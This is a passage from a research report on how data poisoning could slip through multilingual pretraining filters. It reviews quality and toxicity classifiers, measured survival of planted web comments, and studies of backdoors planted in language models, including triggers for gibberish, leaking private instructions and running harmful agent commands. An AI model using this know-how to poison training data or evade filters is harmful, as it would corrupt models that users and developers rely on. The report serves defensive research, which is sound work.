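Every classifier improved on the rules alone, and the differences between classifiers are small. A version trained only on English did nearly as well at the 1B size, but at the 8B size it scored 59.3% on a test of cultural knowledge, against 61.6% for the version trained on all the languages. An English standard of quality may therefore leave a model with less knowledge of other cultures, although translated training examples seem to prevent this.

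The evidence is weaker for smaller languages because few benchmarks exist for them. For languages between the 21st and 100th largest, Sabolčec and colleagues checked only whether the classifier scored encyclopedia-style articles higher than web pages. A language model wrote the articles, in languages that included Kazakh, Assamese and Basque. The classifier told the two kinds of text apart even in languages missing from its training data, but its scores for those languages were lower overall. The lower scores do little harm if developers keep the top 10% of each language separately, as the study did. A single cut-off for all languages would remove too much text in the languages missing from the training data.

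For still smaller languages, they compared the classifier's scores with ratings from three large language models. The correlations were positive except for one in each of two languages. This is encouraging, but the comparison assumes that a large language model can judge the quality of text in a language it has seen very little of.

### Benchmark scores and planted text

These studies are good evidence against the claim that quality filters fail outside English. A classifier can apply a standard of quality learned in one language to another, even when the two are as different as Swedish and French. But all three studies measure a filter by the benchmark scores of a model trained on the text it keeps, and a few planted documents would barely change those scores.

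Turki and colleagues acknowledge that their classifiers may respond to the formatting of Wikipedia articles and instruction data, which looks similar in every language, rather than to the substance of a text. This would hardly matter for raising benchmark scores, but it would be a serious problem for filtering poison, because a false article can have the same format as a true one.

In an experiment closer to the poisoning problem, they replaced the random bad examples with pages ranked between the 50th and 75th percentiles, which tend to be fluent but uninformative, such as repetitive instructions and empty advice. French scores rose by about 0.8 points for both the pooled and the separate classifier, and Spanish scores by 0.3. A classifier can therefore learn to reject some text that reads well. But such text is not poison, and no published version of these classifiers, in English or any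 other language, was trained on poisoned documents.

### How much text stays where there is no classifier

Open classifiers now exist for more than 100 languages, but classifier-filtered datasets cover fewer. FineWeb2-HQ covers 20 languages. MuRating, a similar method, covers 17, but none of its code, data or weights has been released. FineWeb2 uses no quality classifier, so it keeps all text that passes its filtering rules.

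Developers also filter less strictly where text is scarce. FineWeb2-HQ keeps 10% of the text in high-resource languages but 56% in Arabic. Turki and colleagues tried keeping only 10% of the Arabic text and repeating it ten times, or keeping 20% and repeating it five times. With the pooled classifier, scores fell from 37.6% to 37.0% and 37.1%. The drop is not much larger than the random variation, but it gives developers no reason to filter Arabic more strictly. They should have even less reason to do so in languages with a hundredth as much text. If planted pages are of average quality, far more of them will pass a filter that keeps 56% than one that keeps 10%.

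Where no quality classifier exists for a language, a developer can keep all the text or a random sample of it. *Apertus* kept about a third of the text in the first phase of training, both for languages with a classifier and for those without one. At equal rates like these, badly written poison is more likely to get through random sampling than through a classifier. Poison that the classifier would rank in the top third is less likely to get through, because random sampling discards two thirds of such pages and the classifier keeps them all.

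A missing classifier therefore gives an attacker a clear advantage only if the poison is of poor quality or the developer keeps a larger share of text in the unfiltered languages than in the filtered ones. A developer would do the latter by using FineWeb2-HQ's top 10% of text for 20 languages and all of FineWeb2 for the rest.

Developers have little incentive to extend quality filters to smaller languages. In the 8B experiment, Sabolčec and colleagues used FineWeb2-HQ's classifiers for 20 languages and random samples for the others, and the model averaged 53.0% on the benchmarks. Extending a classifier to all languages raised the average to 53.4% at most. The benchmarks mostly test larger languages, so speakers of smaller ones may gain more than the average shows, but a developer who looks only at the average would see hardly any benefit.

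### How toxicity filters work

The simplest toxicity filter is a wordlist, which removes a page that contains a listed word, or more than a set number of them. A wordlist is fast and needs no training data. But it ignores context, so a list that includes "breast" would remove advice on cancer screening along with pornography. It also misses new slang and deliberate misspellings. Exact matching works especially badly in languages such as Turkish and Swahili, where prefixes or suffixes give one root many forms.

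Developers train toxicity classifiers on texts that people have marked as toxic or harmless, usually starting from a pretrained network such as XLM-RoBERTa. The result depends on who marked the texts and where the texts came from. Insults and taboos differ between cultures, and many have no equivalent in another language, so training examples from one language are less useful for detecting toxicity in other languages than for judging quality.

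A classifier gives each text a score, and the developer chooses a cut-off. Two error rates follow from this choice. The true positive rate (TPR) is the share of toxic texts that the filter catches, and the false positive rate (FPR), or false-alarm rate, is the share of harmless texts that it also removes. A lower cut-off raises both. To compare classifiers without choosing a cut-off, researchers often use the area under the curve that plots one rate against the other:

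AUC = ∫ TPR(t) dFPR(t)

where t is the cut-off. The AUC equals the probability that a random toxic text gets a higher score than a random harmless one, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. A good AUC doesn't tell a developer how many harmless pages a particular cut-off would delete.

### Accuracy by language

*Translate, then Detect* compares toxicity classifiers in 17 languages, from Russian, with 605 million documents in FineWeb2, to Amharic, with 280,000. It uses ten existing collections of text written and labelled by people. The researchers ran eight open classifiers either on the original text or on an English translation from one of four translation systems.

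The best combination of translation and English classifier had a higher AUC than the best original-language classifier in 13 of 16 languages. In this comparison, as is usual, the classifier had not trained on text from the same source as the test. Seven languages had a classifier that had trained on such text, and translation had a higher AUC in only three of them. Training data in the right language and style is therefore still valuable, but few languages have it.

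Translation helped more in languages with more text and better translation systems. When the researchers held the two classifiers fixed, the advantage of translating grew with the number of FineWeb2 documents in the language for all four translation systems. Translation helped least in low-resource languages, which most need a substitute for the classifiers they lack.

For six of the seven languages that the study treats as low-resource, large language models were worse than ordinary toxicity classifiers at judging whether translated text was toxic. When used as translators, they sometimes refused to translate toxic text, which leaves the filter without a translation of the text it is meant to catch. Extra training on translation stopped Llama 3.1 from refusing, but it could also make toxicity detection less accurate in low-resource languages.

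*Unified Game Moderation* (2025) reports a test of a multilingual toxicity classifier on chat messages from video games. People checked the classifier's labels on 450 lines for each game and language. It did best in German. In Japanese and several other languages, the unweighted average F1 across categories of toxicity differed markedly from the average weighted by how common each category is. This suggests that the classifier detected some kinds of abuse much better than others. Japanese has a great deal of text on the web, so having plenty of text in a language doesn't guarantee a good toxicity filter.

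Neither AUC nor F1 gives the false-alarm rate for web pages in a particular language. The tests also use short comments and posts, whereas a pretraining filter works on whole documents, such as news reports that quote an insult or court records that describe a crime. And they exclude the languages of greatest interest here, because testing a language requires toxic text that someone has already collected and labelled. Accuracy is therefore unknown for almost all the languages in FineWeb2.

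### Which languages have a toxicity filter

Labelled toxicity data exists for very few languages. The Multilingual Toxicity Dataset, which *GemDetox at TextDetox CLEF 2025* (2025) uses to train a system that rewrites abusive sentences, covers 15 languages. Of the eight classifiers in *Translate, then Detect*, five handle a single language, one handles seven and one handles nine. The eighth nominally supports 102 languages because its underlying network does, but it was trained on toxicity examples from the same dataset as an English-only classifier in the comparison.

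Published pipelines for pretraining data cover even fewer languages. For toxicity, FineWeb2 has only a blocklist of adult sites, and *Apertus* has classifiers for nine languages, about 0.5% of those it covers. *Apertus* lists the removal of toxic content under legal and ethical compliance, along with the removal of personal data and of sites that have opted out of AI crawling. The opt-out filter works on web addresses and applies to every dataset, but the toxicity filter needs a classifier for each language, so it covers only nine.

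*Apertus* lacks filters for Arabic and Hindi as well as for low-resource languages, although FineWeb2 contains 58 million documents in Arabic and 21 million in Hindi. *Translate, then Detect* tested several toxicity classifiers, including an open one that supports Arabic, Hindi and Amharic. The missing filters therefore partly reflect the developers' choices, not only a lack of tools.

Even in the nine languages, the filter always removes the top-scoring 5% of documents, however much of the text is toxic. If 1% of the documents in a language are toxic, then even a perfect classifier removes four harmless documents for every toxic one. If 10% are toxic, at least half of the toxic documents stay in. More generally, with a toxic share p, the share of removed documents that are harmless is at least

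(0.05 − p) / 0.05 when p is below 0.05,

and the share of toxic documents that remain is at least

(p − 0.05) / p when p is above 0.05.

When a filter removes a fixed share of documents, a poor classifier removes as many as a good one, so the size of the filtered corpus can't be used to tell whether the filter removed the wrong documents.

Sabolčec and colleagues suggest that their method for filtering by quality could extend to toxicity, which would avoid the need to translate everything. Translating 0.1% of the text in 100 languages took them about 750 hours of processor time, so translating all of it would take about 750,000 hours. But the results of *Translate, then Detect* suggest that the method would work worse for toxicity than for quality. A translation can preserve the structure and information of a page while losing the force of an insult, and translations are worst in the smallest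 languages.

### Poison that a toxicity filter could catch

Toxicity filters detect overt abuse, so they can catch only poison that contains it. An attacker who wanted a model to produce racial hatred might plant pages full of it. In *Apertus*, the filter would probably rank such a page in German among the most toxic 5% and remove it, but the same page in Swahili would face only the rules and the random sampling. This weakness in low-resource languages also exposes their speakers to abuse that nobody planted.

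Much of the poison researchers have studied contains no abusive language. Graf and colleagues used texts that praised a company, and the documents from Poison Fountain were faulty but not insulting. A toxicity filter would let such texts through as easily in English as in Swahili, and a more accurate filter would let them through even more reliably because it would raise fewer false alarms about harmless-looking text.

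The gap between languages in protection against abusive poison also depends on the pipeline. FineWeb and FineWeb2 as published use no toxicity classifier in any language, so the same blocklist of web addresses screens abusive pages in English and Swahili. If a developer adds a quality classifier for the larger languages, it will probably remove many abusive pages there, even though it isn't designed to detect abuse, because a page of insults has little educational value. The smaller languages would again have less protection.

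## How much planted text survives filtering and mixing

Graf and colleagues directly measured how much planted text survives, because benchmark scores don't show whether it reaches a model. Their method, HalfLife, estimates the inclusion probability, which is the chance that text an outsider tries to place on the web ends up in the final training corpus. They applied it to comments on articles and blog posts, using Dolma 3's English-only pipeline.

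### The HalfLife estimate

HalfLife multiplies three probabilities:

P(include) = P(injectable) × P(captured) × P(not filtered)

P(injectable) is the chance that an outsider can add text to a crawled page. P(captured) is the chance that the added text is still there after extraction. P(not filtered) is the chance that the page then passes the filters.

Graf and colleagues scanned 181,857 pages from a December 2025 snapshot of Common Crawl and found comments on 3.4% of them. They replaced these comments with planted question-and-answer pairs, 37.5 words long on average, and ran the altered pages through the pipeline. They edited only archived copies and posted nothing on real websites.

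| Stage | Share that passes | Share of all crawled pages left |
|---|---|---|
| Page has comments | 3.4% | 3.4% |
| Extraction keeps the comment | 71.9% | 2.4% |
| Rule-based filters | 28.8% | 0.70% |
| English filter | 40.4% | 0.28% |
| Quality classifier | 47.1% | 0.13% |

The three filters together let through 5.5% of the pages that reached them, which gives an inclusion probability of about 0.13%. Deduplicating whole documents made no difference, presumably because each planted comment was on a different page.

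The filters seem to have reacted to the pages rather than to the comments. With their original comments, 7.2% of the pages passed, which Graf and colleagues do not consider significantly different from the rate with planted comments. The English filter's 40.4% pass rate is close to the share of all crawled documents that FineWeb classifies as English, so this filter probably removed pages mostly because the article was in another language. Survival also did not rise significantly when a language model reworded the comments over several rounds with feedback from the filters. HalfLife therefore mainly measures how often the pipeline keeps pages with comments.

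The method can also rule out a route for planting text, such as advertising. Graf and colleagues examined more than a million advertising slots in archived pages and found no text advertisements, because the advertisements load only when a browser runs the page's scripts. Even when they ran the scripts on 10,000 pages, the extracted text contained nothing written by an advertiser.

The inclusion probability of 0.13% may be too high for comments, because the 3.4% includes pages that accept comments only from registered users. In the paper's breakdown by platform, only 84,429 of 372,883 pages with comments, or 23%, had a form that didn't require an account. Counting only these would lower the inclusion probability to about 0.03%. This correction is rough because the breakdown and the main estimate use different page counts. The estimate may also be too high because archived copies don't show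 spam protection that runs on a site's server.

Graf and colleagues point out that 0.13% is more than Wikipedia's share of the documents in Dolma 3, which is 0.067%. The comparison is loose because 0.13% is a share of crawled pages, while 0.067% is a share of the finished corpus, which is much smaller than the crawl. A poisoned page also contains only one short planted comment, so the poison's share of the words would be far below its share of the pages.

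### What the comments did to models

Graf and colleagues tested whether such comments change a model, using comments that praised one company over a rival. They trained models of five sizes on web text from Dolma 3 and chose the share of poisoned tokens themselves. They then instruction-tuned each model, which means training it further on example requests and answers, using only clean data. They measured how often each model assigned a higher probability to an answer favouring the planted company than to the same answer with the names swapped. The table shows the increase over an unpoisoned model of the same size, in percentage points.

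| Parameters | 0.1% poison, before tuning | 0.1% poison, after tuning | 0.001% poison, before tuning | 0.001% poison, after tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 65 million | 18.6 | 7.4 | 3.0 | 1.8 |
| 150 million | 20.1 | 5.6 | 4.7 | 3.1 |
| 260 million | 19.6 | 4.9 | 6.5 | 4.2 |
| 709 million | 20.7 | 0.9 | 11.1 | 1.5 |
| 1.3 billion | 19.0 | 2.6 | 11.2 | 2.3 |

At the highest poison rate, instruction tuning left about 40% of the effect in the smallest model and less than 15% in the two largest. These results are for comments formatted as a chat, with user and assistant labels. Most real comments lack these labels, and without them the effect in the largest model disappeared after tuning (−0.3 points). The scores cover only three pairs of companies with 20 test questions each, so differences of a point or two may be noise. Still, the experiment gives little reason to expect that a few comments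 about aircraft will noticeably bias a large chatbot.

### A matched test across languages

The filters and the planted comments in HalfLife were all English. Graf and colleagues suggest that poison could saturate a lower-resource language more easily, but this is untested, and their figures can't simply be carried over to a multilingual pipeline. Extraction should work about equally well in any language. The number of open comment sections may differ, for example if speakers of a language write mostly on closed social networks. The filters would differ most. The English filter would become a language identification (LID) step that has to recognize the language, and the quality classifier might be replaced by random sampling or dropped.

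None of the filter studies described so far ran the same planted text in several languages through one pipeline. Translation experiments have measured how many poisoned sentence pairs pass certain filters, but sentence pairs are a different kind of data from web pages. A suitable test would take fairly few resources, because it requires no model training and can run entirely offline.

Researchers would write harmless stand-ins for poison, such as claims that favour a fictional company, and have native speakers translate them from English into several low-resource languages. These should include one language with its own script and one closely related to a much larger language, since language identification makes different errors on them. Machine translation alone would be a poor choice because a filter might reject a clumsy translation for its style. The researchers would then insert the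 texts into archived pages in the same language, some as comments and some as whole pages. They would test both because most pipelines label and score whole documents, and those results reveal little about a short comment within one.

Each planted text would also need a clean counterpart of the same length, topic and format. All the texts would go through one multilingual pipeline, such as FineWeb2's, with a record of the losses at each stage. If S is the share of texts that survive, two comparisons are of interest. Comparing S_poison in language L with S_poison in English shows whether poison passes more easily in L. The ratio

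S_clean / S_poison

shows whether the filters in a given language remove poison more often than similar clean text. A ratio of 1 means that they can't tell the two apart.

Suppose the English filters keep 20% of clean texts and 10% of poisoned ones, while the filters for a low-resource language keep 60% of both. The low-resource filters can't distinguish poison from clean text, and poison gets through them six times as often as through the English ones. If they kept only 5% of both, they still couldn't distinguish the two, but poison would get through half as often as in English. The ratio of poisoned to clean survival rates is 1 in both cases, so a study that reported only that ratio would miss the difference.

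Estimating a survival rate of 5.5% to within one percentage point would take about 2,000 texts per language. Reliably distinguishing 5.5% from 7.2% would take about 3,200 texts of each kind.

### How many poisoned documents are enough

To interpret a survival rate, we need to know how much poison an attack requires. The first experiments to answer this for pretraining measured that amount as a share of the data. In *Persistent Pre-Training Poisoning of LLMs*, Zhang, Rando and colleagues (2024) trained models with 604 million to 7 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens from Dolma, an English corpus, and made 0.1% of the tokens poison. They tried four attacks and then gave the models ordinary post-training, which turns a pretrained model into a chatbot.

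Three of the attacks still had a measurable effect afterwards. One made the model produce gibberish in response to a trigger, another made it repeat its private instructions, and the third gave it a preference for certain products or false facts. The fourth, meant to make the model comply with harmful requests, did not measurably persist. The gibberish attack worked even when only 0.001% of the training data was poisoned, or about a million tokens.

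Zhang and colleagues added the poison directly to the corpus and did not test any filters. They argued that some of it would probably pass most filters, partly because it was written in English. This is surely right for an English-only pipeline, but the concern about low-resource languages is the reverse, that poison may pass because filters are weaker in those languages.

If an attacker needed to poison a fixed share of the data, poisoning would get harder as training sets grew. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples* by training models with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters. They used about 20 tokens of text per parameter, so larger models trained on more text. Each model's training data included 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents. They ran every configuration three times, for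 a total of 72 models.

Each poisoned document began with an excerpt from the Pile, a mostly English collection, followed by a trigger and gibberish. Souly and colleagues counted an attack as successful if adding the trigger to a prompt raised perplexity, a measure of how improbable a text is, by more than 50. With 250 documents, the rise exceeded 200 at every model size, while 100 documents were not enough. The 250 documents made up 0.0035% of the smallest model's training tokens and 0.00016% of the largest model's.

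Souly and colleagues found the same pattern with a backdoor that made a model switch from English to German. They continued training a half-trained 6.9-billion-parameter model, using poison rates from 0.1% to 5%. The attack success rate depended mainly on how many poisoned examples the model had seen, not their share of the data. Further training on clean text slowly weakened the backdoor. They did not test whether their pretraining backdoors survive realistic post-training.

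The figure of 250 does not hold for every behaviour. *SilentCall* (2026) reports 161 fine-tuning runs intended to give a 4-billion-parameter model a backdoor in its use of software tools. None succeeded with fewer than 750 poisoned examples, even when these made up 49% of the data, and success became common from about 1,000. Here too, success depended on the number of poisoned examples rather than their share of the data, but the number needed was several times higher.

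Poison can also have a stronger effect in larger models after post-training, although the planted comments had a weaker one at the highest poison rate. Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, trained models on 100 billion tokens of English text from FineWeb, with 0.1% poison. The backdoor was meant to make a software agent run a harmful command in response to a trigger. After clean post-training, and with the more effective of two kinds of trigger, the model with 4 billion parameters ran the command at least once in 32 attempts on 92.7% of test prompts, compared with 51.9% for the model with 1.7 billion parameters and 13.1% for the one with 0.6 billion. The backdoor's success rate in the largest model was still above zero with 0.0005% poison, or about 500,000 tokens, which is close to the 420,000 in the 250 documents of Souly and colleagues. A preference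 for one company and a triggered command are very different behaviours, so the two trends don't contradict each other, but neither can be generalised to all poisoning.

These results weaken the argument from saturation. A hundred planted pages may be a tenth of a small language's corpus, but if success depends on the number of documents, that large share doesn't help the attacker. The near-constant number applies to backdoors, though, where clean text does little to counteract the poison because it rarely contains the trigger. An opinion planted without a trigger has to compete with all the other training text on the same subject. A small language has less of that text, so the poison's share may matter more for opinions, at least in the model's output in that language. No experiment described here tested this, because none planted poison in a low-resource language.

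### What the scaling theory adds

Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026), in *A Solvable Theory of Pre-Training Data Poisoning*, returned to the share of poison but asked about a different kind of harm. They measured how much worse a poisoned model gets at predicting clean text:

Δ(ε) = P_poisoned(ε) / P_clean − 1 ≈ C · ε^a

Here ε is the share of tokens that are poison, P is perplexity on clean text, and C and a are constants fitted to the results. The models had 135 million to 1.3 billion parameters and trained on C4, a corpus of English web text. The poison contained either gibberish or French translations of English documents.

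The fitted values of the exponent a weren't whole numbers, and they changed with model size and over the course of training. A simple argument would give a = 2, so that halving the poison cuts the damage to a quarter. A model fully trained on clean text is at the lowest point of its error curve, where the curve is flat. A little poison shifts the parameters by an amount proportional to ε, and near that point the error grows with the square of the shift.

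Halder and colleagues explain this by the importance of rare examples. A learner that discounts extreme examples loses information, while one that takes them seriously also gives more weight to poison. They worked out the best compromise in a simplified regression model in which the chance of an example larger than t is t^(−q). The damage is then proportional to

ε^(q/(q+2)) when data is scarce relative to the number of parameters, and

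ε^(2−2/q) when data is plentiful.

For q = 2, the exponent is 0.5 when data is scarce, so cutting the poison rate to a hundredth only cuts the damage to a tenth. When data is plentiful, the exponent is 1 and the damage also falls to a hundredth. The damage falls less with scarce data because a parameter's few clean examples can't outweigh even one poisoned example.

The theory doesn't contradict the result of Souly and colleagues, because it concerns general damage, not backdoors. A backdoor can work perfectly while the model's predictions on clean text hardly change. The regression model has no languages in it, and its link to real language models rests on assumptions that Halder and colleagues leave for future work. Its finding that even a little poison does lasting damage when data is scarce therefore may not apply to low-resource languages.

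### How upsampling multiplies the poison

If the number of poisoned examples matters, so may the number of times a model sees each one. Developers of multilingual models often upsample small corpora, because otherwise English would crowd them out. A common formula is

p_i = n_i^(1/T) / Σ_j n_j^(1/T)

where n_i is the number of tokens in language i, p_i is its share of training, and T is a setting called the temperature. At T = 1, each language keeps its natural share, and higher values make the shares more equal.

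In this example, a model trains on a corpus with 1 trillion tokens of English and 100 million tokens of language L, for about as many tokens as the corpus contains. The table shows L's share of training and how often each document in L appears compared with its natural rate.

| T | Share of L | Times each document's natural rate |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.01% | 1 |
| 1.25 | 0.06% | 6.3 |
| 1.5 | 0.21% | 21.5 |
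| 2 | 0.99% | 99 |

At T = 1.5, training passes over all of L about 21 times and over English about once. Planted documents in L are repeated along with the clean ones, so their share of L stays the same, but twelve planted documents would appear about 258 times in training.

Twelve documents in L, each repeated 21 times, may not be as effective as 250 different documents in English. Souly and colleagues counted separate documents, each with its own excerpt and its own gibberish. A model trained on one document 21 times may memorise it without learning the general rule that connects the trigger to the behaviour. But Souly and colleagues suspect that the poison's effect depends on the number of training steps that include it, which repetition would increase. Comparing 250 different documents with 12 repeated 21 times each could settle this.

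A limit on repetition also limits the multiplier. If a developer allows at most four passes over any corpus, a planted document in L appears no more than four times, however high the temperature. The developers of Apertus did not upsample at all, so the mixing step gave a planted document in a small language no extra weight. Scores dropped slightly when Turki and colleagues repeated Arabic text five or ten times, which gives developers some reason not to repeat text much more than that.

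Deduplication removes repeated pages before mixing, so upsampling multiplies only what is left. If someone posts the same page on 250 websites, only one copy remains, and at T = 1.5 the model trains on it about 21 times. Deduplication doesn't help against 250 differently worded pages, or against one comment posted under 250 different articles when the pipeline compares whole documents.

Survival and repetition can be combined in one expression. If an attacker tries to plant text on N pages, the expected number of times the model sees it is

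N × P(include) × r

where r is the average number of passes over the corpus. With the 0.13% from HalfLife and one pass, 250 appearances in English would take attempts on about 190,000 crawled pages, most of which have no comments. Upsampling by a factor of 21.5 gives the attacker more appearances per attempt in L than in English unless P(include) is at least 21.5 times lower in L. Nobody can say how likely that is until someone measures P(include) outside English.

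### Defences in the pipeline

Graf and colleagues propose several defences but don't test them. An extraction program could remove comments or send them through separate filters. A provenance check could flag pages that accept posts from anyone, or give those pages less weight. Developers could compare snapshots of the same page from different crawls and treat new comments as riskier. Website owners could require accounts, limit how fast anyone can post and use moderation tools.

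The pipeline checks have an advantage for small languages because they use information about where a text came from and when it appeared. A program can recognise a comment form under a page in Lingala without understanding any Lingala. However, removing comments may do more harm in these languages, because comments are one of the few sources of everyday writing for training when the other web text is mostly scripture and encyclopedia articles. Comparing snapshots requires at least two copies of a page, and it cannot detect poison that was there when the crawler first visited.

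Another possible defence is to have a language model rephrase web pages in cleaner prose before training, as some developers do. When Graf and colleagues tried this on English pages, gibberish survived in only 1.2% of documents and the trigger for a harmful-request attack in 6.7%. But claims that one company was better than another survived in 65.3%, since a faithful paraphrase keeps the meaning of a sentence whether or not it is true. The rewriting model might lose more of the planted claims in a language it handles poorly, but it would probably also garble more of the genuine text.

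## Cases of bad text in small languages reaching models

Graf and colleagues planted comments only in archived copies of web pages. On the live web, people have filled whole sites with bad text in small languages, mostly without meaning harm. Some of that text has very probably reached language models.

### Scots and Greenlandic Wikipedia

Wikipedia supplies an unusually large share of the training text in small languages. Wikipedia and Bible sites together dominate most of the FineWeb2 corpora, and multilingual BERT, an influential earlier model, depended on Wikipedia even more. Hugging Face's *BERT multilingual base model (cased)*, the model's public description, lists its training data as the 104 languages with the largest Wikipedias. The developers also under-sampled the larger editions, which gave the smaller ones more weight than their share of the text.

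The best-known bad Wikipedia edition is in Scots, a close relative of English. Between 2013 and 2020, an American teenager who did not speak Scots made more than 100,000 edits to it. According to the news site Verdict, the user translated individual words, not always correctly, and kept the English grammar and sentence structure. The edits were always public, but the press did not report on them until August 2020.

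Accounts differ on how much of the edition the teenager wrote. ArtsJournal's *US Teen Wrote 20,000 Wikipedia Entries In a Language They Don’t Speak* (2020) cites Engadget's figure of 49%, while other reports give nearly 23,000 articles and describe that as about a third. The edition had about 55,000 articles in 2018, and 23,000 would be 42% of that, so the true share is probably between the two. Editors later deleted most of the teenager's articles.

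The teenager seems to have acted in good faith. Scots Wikipedia had 55,000 articles, so it was probably among the 104 editions used to train multilingual BERT. If so, the text reached a widely used model. Deleting an article doesn't remove it from web archives, and the snapshots behind FineWeb2 cover the same years, so FineWeb2 could still contain some of the deleted text. It is unknown whether any of this changed a model's English, and it would be hard to find out because the articles were already close to English.

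Bad pages can also make a model's faults harder to detect. In Quartz's *The Scots Wikipedia page scandal highlights AI’s data problem* (2020), the computer scientist Jeanna Matthews points out that developers often test models on Wikipedia text. A model that has learned false Scots could therefore do well on a test written in the same false Scots.

A member of the committee that oversees Wikipedia's language editions announced the closure of Greenlandic Wikipedia on 12 September 2025, for reasons given in Meta-Wiki's *Closure of Greenlandic Wikipedia* (2025). Greenlandic has roughly 60,000 speakers, but only one or two had contributed in two decades. Most articles were short or unintelligible. Contributors had pasted in text from experimental translation programs and later from tools such as Google Translate. This often produced nonsense, which the only active administrator, who had academic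 expertise in Greenlandic, had to find and delete.

The committee feared harm to the language itself. It did not accuse anyone of sabotage or trace any article into a model's training data. It moved the remaining content to the Incubator, a site for trial editions, so closing the encyclopedia did not take all the text offline. The case is most useful as evidence about oversight, because a fluent false article has a good chance of staying up if a language's encyclopedia has one reviewer who can only delete nonsense as it arrives.

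### An audit of the non-English editions

Scots and Greenlandic could be exceptions, so a broader survey is needed to judge how common such problems are. Tatariya, Kulmizev and colleagues (2024), in *How Good is Your Wikipedia?*, applied filters meant for noisy web text to every edition except English. They first removed characters from scripts that a language doesn't officially use. They then removed exact copies of articles, and finally near-copies, which they defined by the Jaccard similarity

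J(A, B) = |A ∩ B| / |A ∪ B|

where A and B are the sets of text fragments in two articles. J is 0 if the articles share nothing and 1 if their fragments are identical. The cut-off was 0.85.

| Filter | Documents removed | Characters removed |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong script | 0.01% | 3.33% |
| Exact copies | 1% | 0.16% |
| Near-copies | 28.33% | 8.18% |
| All three | 29.36% | 11.68% |

Losses varied widely between editions. The Yorùbá edition lost almost 60% of its 33,819 documents as exact copies, many of them containing only the Yorùbá word for "reference". The Assamese article on Alexander Fleming was mostly copied directly from the English one. The filter for near-copies removed 80% of the 6.1 million documents in the edition in Cebuano, a language of the Philippines. Tatariya and colleagues cite an earlier estimate that 99% of the Cebuano articles were created by bots, programs that fill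 in templates automatically.

Some small editions were good. Tatariya and colleagues sorted the editions into four tiers by how much text survived, and 113 of the languages with the fewest resources were in the top tier. Swedish and Vietnamese, which have far more text, were in the third because bots had written many of their articles. A language's size is therefore a poor guide to the quality of its Wikipedia, though a small edition may depend on a handful of careful editors.

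Multilingual BERT was apparently trained on the raw text of several bot-heavy Wikipedia editions, including Cebuano. To see how much such text matters, Tatariya and colleagues trained small models in 50 languages on either the raw or the filtered editions and tested them on sorting texts by topic. Most scores differed by less than 0.05 on a scale from 0 to 1. The Cebuano model improved by 12% with filtering, but the score for Acehnese, an Indonesian language, fell by 0.12. The Acehnese edition had only 13,000 documents, and filtering removed over half of them.

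When the researchers instead adapted an existing multilingual model to Acehnese, the filtered text raised its score by 0.08. A model already trained on other languages can apparently do without more of a small corpus than a model trained from scratch. This result favors stricter filtering of small languages, but the tests measured general ability in each language and were not designed to detect effects on English.

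The filters caught repetition and foreign scripts, but the teenager's Scots articles used the right alphabet and covered different subjects, so most would presumably have passed.

Errors in Wikipedia can also reach a model indirectly, through the filters that developers build from it. Tatariya and colleagues give the example of CCNet, an influential pipeline for web text whose language identification (LID) classifier was trained on Wikipedia. If much of an edition is false Scots or template text, a filter built on it may favor such text and reject real prose. No published experiment seems to have measured the size of this effect.

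### Machine translation on the open web

Outside Wikipedia, translation programs have produced far more text than one person could. Thompson, Dhaliwal and colleagues (2024), in *A Shocking Amount of the Web is Machine Translated*, estimated how much by looking for sentences that appear in many languages. Such sentences are probably machine translated. Few people would pay human translators to put an article about boat ownership into a dozen languages, but a program can do it almost for free.

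Thompson and colleagues started from ccMatrix, a collection of 10.9 billion sentence pairs from 32 Common Crawl snapshots taken between December 2017 and February 2020. Its creators had paired sentences in different languages whose multilingual embeddings were close. Thompson and colleagues merged pairs that shared a sentence. For example, an English–Spanish pair and an English–Portuguese pair with the same English sentence became one group of three. After removing duplicates, they had about 2.2 billion groups, containing 6.4 billion sentences in 90 languages.

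A program then estimated translation quality in samples of one million sentence pairs for each of eight language directions. Professional linguists also sorted 10,000 English sentences by topic.

| Languages in the group | Share of all sentences | Average quality score | Length of English sentences, in characters | English sentences on "conversation and opinion" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 42.9% | 74.5 | 103.7 | 22.5% |
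| 3–4 | 29.7% | 72.7 | 86.0 | 29.9% |
| 5–7 | 15.7% | 70.4 | 71.2 | 33.3% |
| 8 or more | 11.7% | 68.3 | 59.9 | 40.1% |

The last three rows add up to 57.1%, which is the share of sentences in this collection of translations that exist in at least three languages. It is easy to misread as the share of the web that is machine-translated, but it includes originals as well as translations and excludes sentences that have no translation.

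In the ten languages with the most text, the average sentence belonged to a group of translations in 4.0 languages, compared with 8.6 in the ten with the least. Because quality falls as these groups grow, Thompson and colleagues conclude that most of the translated text in lower-resource languages is machine output. They also argue that machine output makes up a large part of all web text in those languages, because many of the sentences have a translation somewhere.

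The first conclusion is better supported than the second. Total sentence counts were available for only 54 of the 90 languages, so nobody could calculate what share of the text in the 36 smallest has a translation. The quality scores come entirely from pairs among English, German, French, Japanese and Chinese, so extending them to smaller languages is an inference. The neural network that computed the embeddings is also biased toward machine output over human translations, which could inflate the estimate. One piece of outside support comes from the developers of ParaCrawl, another collection of translations, who told Thompson and colleagues that simple rules against common translation plug-ins removed most of their text in low-resource languages that popular translation systems cover.

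Languages without machine translation do not have this problem, at least in this form. The snapshots predate ChatGPT, and translation programs have since improved and now cover more languages, so the current share could be quite different. Newer machine text may also be harder to recognise by its quality.

People put this text online deliberately, but apparently to earn advertising revenue. Thompson and colleagues looked up 100 of the short opinion sentences and found most of them in articles that needed little expertise to write, such as advice on deciding to be happy. The English versions showed no signs of translation, which suggests that English was the source language. Because the sentences came from Common Crawl, any developer who used those snapshots had access to the text, though the study did not check whether it passed a particular model's filters.

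These pages are poor English writing translated into smaller languages, so the study offers no evidence of an effect on English. It does suggest that clumsy translation is too common in these languages to be a useful warning sign of an attack.

Thompson and colleagues propose filtering out machine-translated text by checking how many parallel versions it has. The same check might expose a propaganda campaign that publishes each article in thirty languages, but it would miss poison written in only one language.

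### The Pravda network

The Pravda network is a group of websites in dozens of languages that republish material from Russian state media and pro-Russian Telegram channels. Viginum, the French agency that monitors foreign online interference, exposed it in early 2024. The propaganda is clearly deliberate, but it is less certain that its operators mainly want to influence chatbots. The American Sunlight Project, a research group, argued in 2025 that this is a plausible aim because the sites attract so few human readers. It called the practice "LLM grooming".

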